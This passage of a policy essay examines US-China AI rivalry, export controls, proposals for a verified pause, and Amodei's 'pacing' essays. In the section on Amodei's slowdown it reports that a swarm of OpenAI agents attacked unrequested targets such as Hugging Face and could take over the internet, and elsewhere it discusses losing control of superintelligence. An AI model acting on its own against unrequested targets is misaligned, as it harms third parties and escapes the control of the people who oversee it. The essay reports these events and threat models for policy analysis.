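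Nvidia has an interest in that market, though this doesn't make Huang wrong. A better objection is that Beijing helped bring the figure to zero by telling companies not to buy. Huang could answer that American policy gave Beijing the reason to do so, but China was funding self-reliance long before 2022. Anthropic points out that the industrial plan Made in China 2025 and the country's main chip investment fund are years older than the controls. It also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imported American chips would slow the domestic effort. If he is right, selling chips to China won't create the dependence that Huang promises.

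Anthropic cites an estimate, based on an analysis of the two companies' product plans, that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. This is good evidence that China's chip factories are far behind, but it greatly overstates how far behind Chinese AI labs are, because Chinese firms also use chips they bought legally, smuggled in or rented abroad. The 2026 figure means Nvidia would produce 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, whereas Rhodium Group estimates that the compute installed in the United States in 2027 will be six or seven times what Chinese firms can use.

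China's legal purchases alone were large. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. About 2.7 million of China's were Nvidia chips modified to comply with the controls. The projection is old and leaves out smuggling, but it suggests that more than half of China's stock came from the company the controls were meant to restrain. CSIS also argued that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one lab. It thought China could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used around 100,000 chips, and would struggle only later, when training a single model takes millions.

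Rhodium Group has tried to estimate how policy could change the American advantage in compute. In its strict scenario, the United States enforces the rules on smuggling and rented compute and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles its advantage in 2027 from six times China's compute to twelve. In the other scenario, Trump makes deals and lets Chinese companies rent compute through the big American cloud providers. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how well China's own chip production goes.

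| US compute as a multiple of China's, 2030 | Chinese chip production disappoints | Chinese chip production succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

The table allows a rough test of Huang's argument. If he is entirely right that strict controls would help Chinese chip production succeed and sales would hold it back, the United States has five times China's compute in 2030 under either policy, but strict enforcement gives it a bigger advantage in 2027. If he is only partly right, strict enforcement also gives it a bigger advantage in 2030. Huang would have a stronger case over a longer period, since a Chinese chip industry that succeeds by 2030 will keep growing afterwards. He could also fairly say that the table leaves out Nvidia's lost revenue and the value of having developers use its software. These are scenarios rather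 than forecasts, and Rhodium Group itself expects a messy outcome between the two.

But compute matters only for the models it produces, and the gap between American and Chinese models is small. Anthropic's May paper put the best American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it called such estimates uncertain. The estimate may understate the American lead, because the leading American labs have stronger models they haven't released, or overstate it, because Chinese labs have begun to withhold their best models.

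Anthropic blames the narrow gap on smuggling, rented chips and distillation, and concludes that the controls work but can be circumvented. Better algorithms are another possible explanation. CSIS expected China to look for ways to train good models with less compute, and if a chip shortage pushes Chinese labs to find them, the controls matter less. Anthropic accepts that Chinese labs are innovating, but thinks they aren't innovating enough to make up for the chips they lack.

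It makes a good argument that better algorithms are "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Labs find better algorithms by running experiments on chips, and chips matter more as AI does more of the research. A Chinese lab with enough compute to train one excellent model may not have enough to find the next idea first. It would then follow closely without ever leading, which is roughly what Chinese labs have done so far.

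A lead of 12 to 24 months is harder to explain. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, halving China's compute sets it back by less than four months. The 2026 scorecard of his forecasts put China's open models three to six months behind, so the two together make ten months at most. Anthropic would need the rest to come from stopping distillation, or from American labs using their extra compute to pull away faster each year. Either could happen, but nobody has yet shown how many months either would add.

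## Why do hawks clash with those who want a pause or cooperation with China?

Hawks argue that if American labs paused, Chinese labs could keep improving their models and would soon take the lead, since they are only months behind. This argument is hard to fault if the United States would be stopping alone, but it doesn't apply to a pause by both countries.

Pause advocates want both the United States and China to stop. Their argument starts from the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people, which Aschenbrenner himself calls unsolved. If nobody can control such AI, everyone loses, whichever country builds it first. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, replied to Aschenbrenner that if racing has some probability of killing everyone, Americans included, Washington might do better to seek global limits. A hawk can answer that there is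 also some probability of Chinese domination, so the argument works only if the risk from racing is large or a deal with China is achievable.

Advocates of cooperation may not want a pause, but they object that containment destroys the trust any agreement needs. In the report by Castillo and Chan, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to compute. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the zero-sum belief that whoever reaches something like AGI first wins.

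When the American lead in AI shrinks, hawks and advocates of cooperation can move in opposite directions, because hawks want to protect what remains of the lead while advocates of cooperation want to stop relying on it. In early 2025, DeepSeek released a model that matched recent American reasoning models. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, concluded that the rational response was to collaborate. Amodei wrote that the releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", a line that ChinaTalk quoted to him in an interview.

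### Could anyone verify a halt?

Aschenbrenner dismissed an early safety treaty because either side could secretly race ahead. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, answered with a detailed draft agreement. The United States and China would lead it, and people could keep using existing AI, but nobody could train much more capable systems. The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, far fewer than the leading labs use, and allows runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only under monitoring. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors could check its use.

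An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at best, so 16 of them would need two years at full speed to reach the limit. Inspectors could therefore ignore small owners and concentrate on data centres. The main danger is a hidden data centre. Ten thousand H100s, working at 40 per cent of their top speed, would pass the limit in three days and could finish a run a hundred times larger in about ten months. CSIS projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, so hiding 10,000 would mean hiding about one chip in 460. During the longer run, inspectors would have months to notice the data centre's electricity use. But smugglers have brought an unknown number of chips into China, and nobody has a register of those.

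Research is harder to watch than chips. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, so a limit that is safe now may be too high in a few years. MIRI's draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, and it relies partly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to catch offenders. MIRI concedes that technical advances could weaken the scheme and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

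Governments could prepare for verification before agreeing to stop anything. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that Washington use its AI talks with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee, and considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down. This might work well between American companies, but an agreement with China would require American labs to admit people China trusts, which hawks who fear the theft of algorithmic secrets would hate.

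### Does Beijing want one?

China's public statements favour cooperation but do not offer to halt AI development. Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI, and the head of the Ministry of State Security wants China to move faster on a system for managing AI's security risks. The Future of Life Institute expects China to understand that limits are in its own interest. That is plausible, since the Communist Party would be unlikely to survive a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

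The terms would matter a lot, though. Goldstein and Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will never sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. It wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI, so as to get a deal that binds both countries. Goldstein and Salib, who recommended collaboration in 2025, now see a use for the hawks' favourite tool, but as a means of bargaining. Amodei, by contrast, wants to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls", which rules out the most valuable concession America could offer.

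Hawks can argue that even if China isn't racing to AGI today, it could start next year. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* points to the Communist Party's record of moving capital quickly once it sees a strategic opportunity, and to China's lead in electric cars and solar panels. This is a good reason not to count on China staying uninterested, but it is also a reason to negotiate before the race starts.

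Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the United States should pause AI research and development first, as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown, for which MIRI's draft is one of his models. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down. This fallback resembles what hawks propose. The plan's weak point is that diplomats may need many months to tell whether China is negotiating or stalling, and America's whole lead is a matter of months.

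Trust is also lacking. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that went viral in China. Liu wrote that other companies would build the models whether or not he slacked off, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", an argument an American hawk could also make. He also compared Anthropic's controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first, and most of the Chinese commenters supported him. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but she reports that the Chinese who know American AI researchers best are starting to think that only hostility to China motivates the Americans' talk of risk. Any agreement would need such people to tell Beijing that the danger is real. One viral post and its comments are weak evidence about a whole profession, but they support the cooperation advocates' claim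 that containment damages trust.

### Amodei's slowdown

Amodei's two essays on "pacing" combine positions from these camps. He uses the word to mean slowing the improvement of the most capable models without halting it. In September 2026, he gave two reasons for doing this: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

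He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because safety researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time. Now they have plenty to study. His plan has three steps: put evaluators inside the companies, have democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and coordinate with authoritarian governments to the extent possible.

Under Amodei's slowdown plan, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China, according to a passage discussed in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). If they slowed any further, Chinese projects could pull ahead, and these would either lose control of their AI or use it to dominate democracies militarily. Amodei therefore also asked Washington for much the same curbs on China that Anthropic had requested in May, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The curbs would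 lengthen the lead and so give democracies more time to slow down.

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law under which a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. He also wrote that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable".

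Amodei's view of a joint pause is not entirely clear. In June, 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* quoted him as saying that "we should be willing to at least try", provided that every relevant player took part and others could verify it, though he doubted that China would act responsibly. A week after the second essay, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support a verifiable global pause that included China. Most of what he has said is consistent if he rejects a pause by the US alone and doubts that a joint one is possible. But one of his reasons for calling a pause undesirable was the great benefits of AI, which a joint pause would also delay.

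### How far a three-month lead goes

Suppose the American lead is three months, the low end of the range in the 2026 scorecard of Aschenbrenner's forecasts. If an American company waits 60 days and its Chinese rival doesn't, the American company loses two-thirds of its lead. A 90-day wait would use up almost all of it, and a second wait, for the next model, would put the American company behind.

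This simple calculation overstates the slowdown, because the company can continue research with its previous model while it waits. Lifland and his colleagues modelled the effect on AI progress. For the longer wait, they generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
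|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. If they are right and nothing slows China, American labs would still be about a month ahead when AI took over AI research, but two weeks to two months behind by the second milestone.

The three-month figure is unreliable because it leaves out unreleased models on both sides. The waiting period would govern what companies do internally, so the gap that matters is the one between their internal models, which outsiders can't measure. Chinese labs also learn by distilling American models, so they would probably slow down a little if the Americans did.

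Tighter controls could allow for some of the delay. Halving China's compute would set it back by nearly four months at the rate of progress Aschenbrenner estimated. Added to the existing three-month lead, that would cover even the five-month delay in the table. But Amodei writes that an extra "year or two" would greatly reduce the risk, and the combined lead would be nearly seven months. Unless the true lead is much longer than it looks, the remaining time has to come from an agreement with China. Lifland thinks the world needs many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, which makes an agreement even harder to avoid.

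There is now a little evidence on the separate question of whether companies would use a lead to improve safety. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model in its first 14 days for research on improving later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this extremely inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres per hour when he ought to stop, and he now thinks 85 would have been a more accurate figure than 50.

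Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the dangerous point. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, nearly all of a three-month lead, so by that sum Anthropic has already promised about as much delay as a hawk could accept. By Lifland's modelling, it has promised two to four weeks and could promise more. Competition at home may explain better than China does why it hasn't. A company that waits alone loses ground to OpenAI long before it loses to DeepSeek, and a law binding all American companies would remove that problem without China's cooperation.

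### Who objected, and why

Both governments disliked the September essay. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. According to Stan, China's commerce ministry took the essay as further proof that America wanted "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation but is openly trying to widen America's lead over it.

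Xiang describes the essay accurately, but rivals have combined export controls with negotiation before. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the years when the superpowers negotiated limits on nuclear missiles. But the two arsenals were roughly equal by then, so neither side was giving up its chance to catch up. Under Amodei's plan, China would come closer to doing that.

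Smaller agreements are evidently possible. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their September talks to define urgent safety concerns and share research. That month the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei applauded the move. The chip controls didn't prevent this, though a hotline requires each side to give up very little compared with a halt.

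The Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reported that President Trump called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Leavy (2026) made the case at more length in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. He thinks there are two ways to win, reaching superintelligence first or producing the free, downloadable model on which everyone else builds, and that Amodei's plan endangers both.

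Leavy's objection about superintelligence is weaker than it looks, because Amodei would slow down only as far as the lead allows. Leavy has a better point about downloadable models. Amodei wants someone to be able to withdraw a model if something goes wrong, which is impossible once people have copied it. China is ahead in downloadable models, with three billion downloads of its Qwen models in six months. But Chinese labs could download an American open model as easily as anyone else, so a hawk has reason to be wary of trying to win this way.

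Other critics think Amodei exaggerates the Chinese threat. Shultz, for example, accuses him of stirring up a cold war. Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a lead in AI would consist of. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots and better factories, and a high benchmark score doesn't mean a country can build drones. This is a real gap in Amodei's argument, which depends on a small advantage in models becoming military domination. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of forgetting, when he turns to China, that AI might escape human control. That seems unfair, because the passage Bauschard quotes begins with Chinese projects running exactly that risk. Finally, Bauschard worries that if America's lead grows, Beijing might fear it is running out of time and act against Taiwan. A slowdown might ease that fear, but tighter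 controls would add to it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei as an advocate for slowing the AI race, pointing out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that keeps every company in its present place benefits the leader, and Amodei did promise that pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". In his second essay, Amodei partly answers this objection by asking for a law and for government power to block dangerous models, so that the industry would no longer police itself.

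Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the hawks about restricting chips but not about hurrying. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the three export-control bills that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to pass. He also agrees with Amodei that the United States has ways to restrain China other than speed, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But he thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence, and that the standard of safety it hopes others will copy is "woefully inadequate". If he is right, export controls give American labs less reason to hurry, because they keep China further behind.
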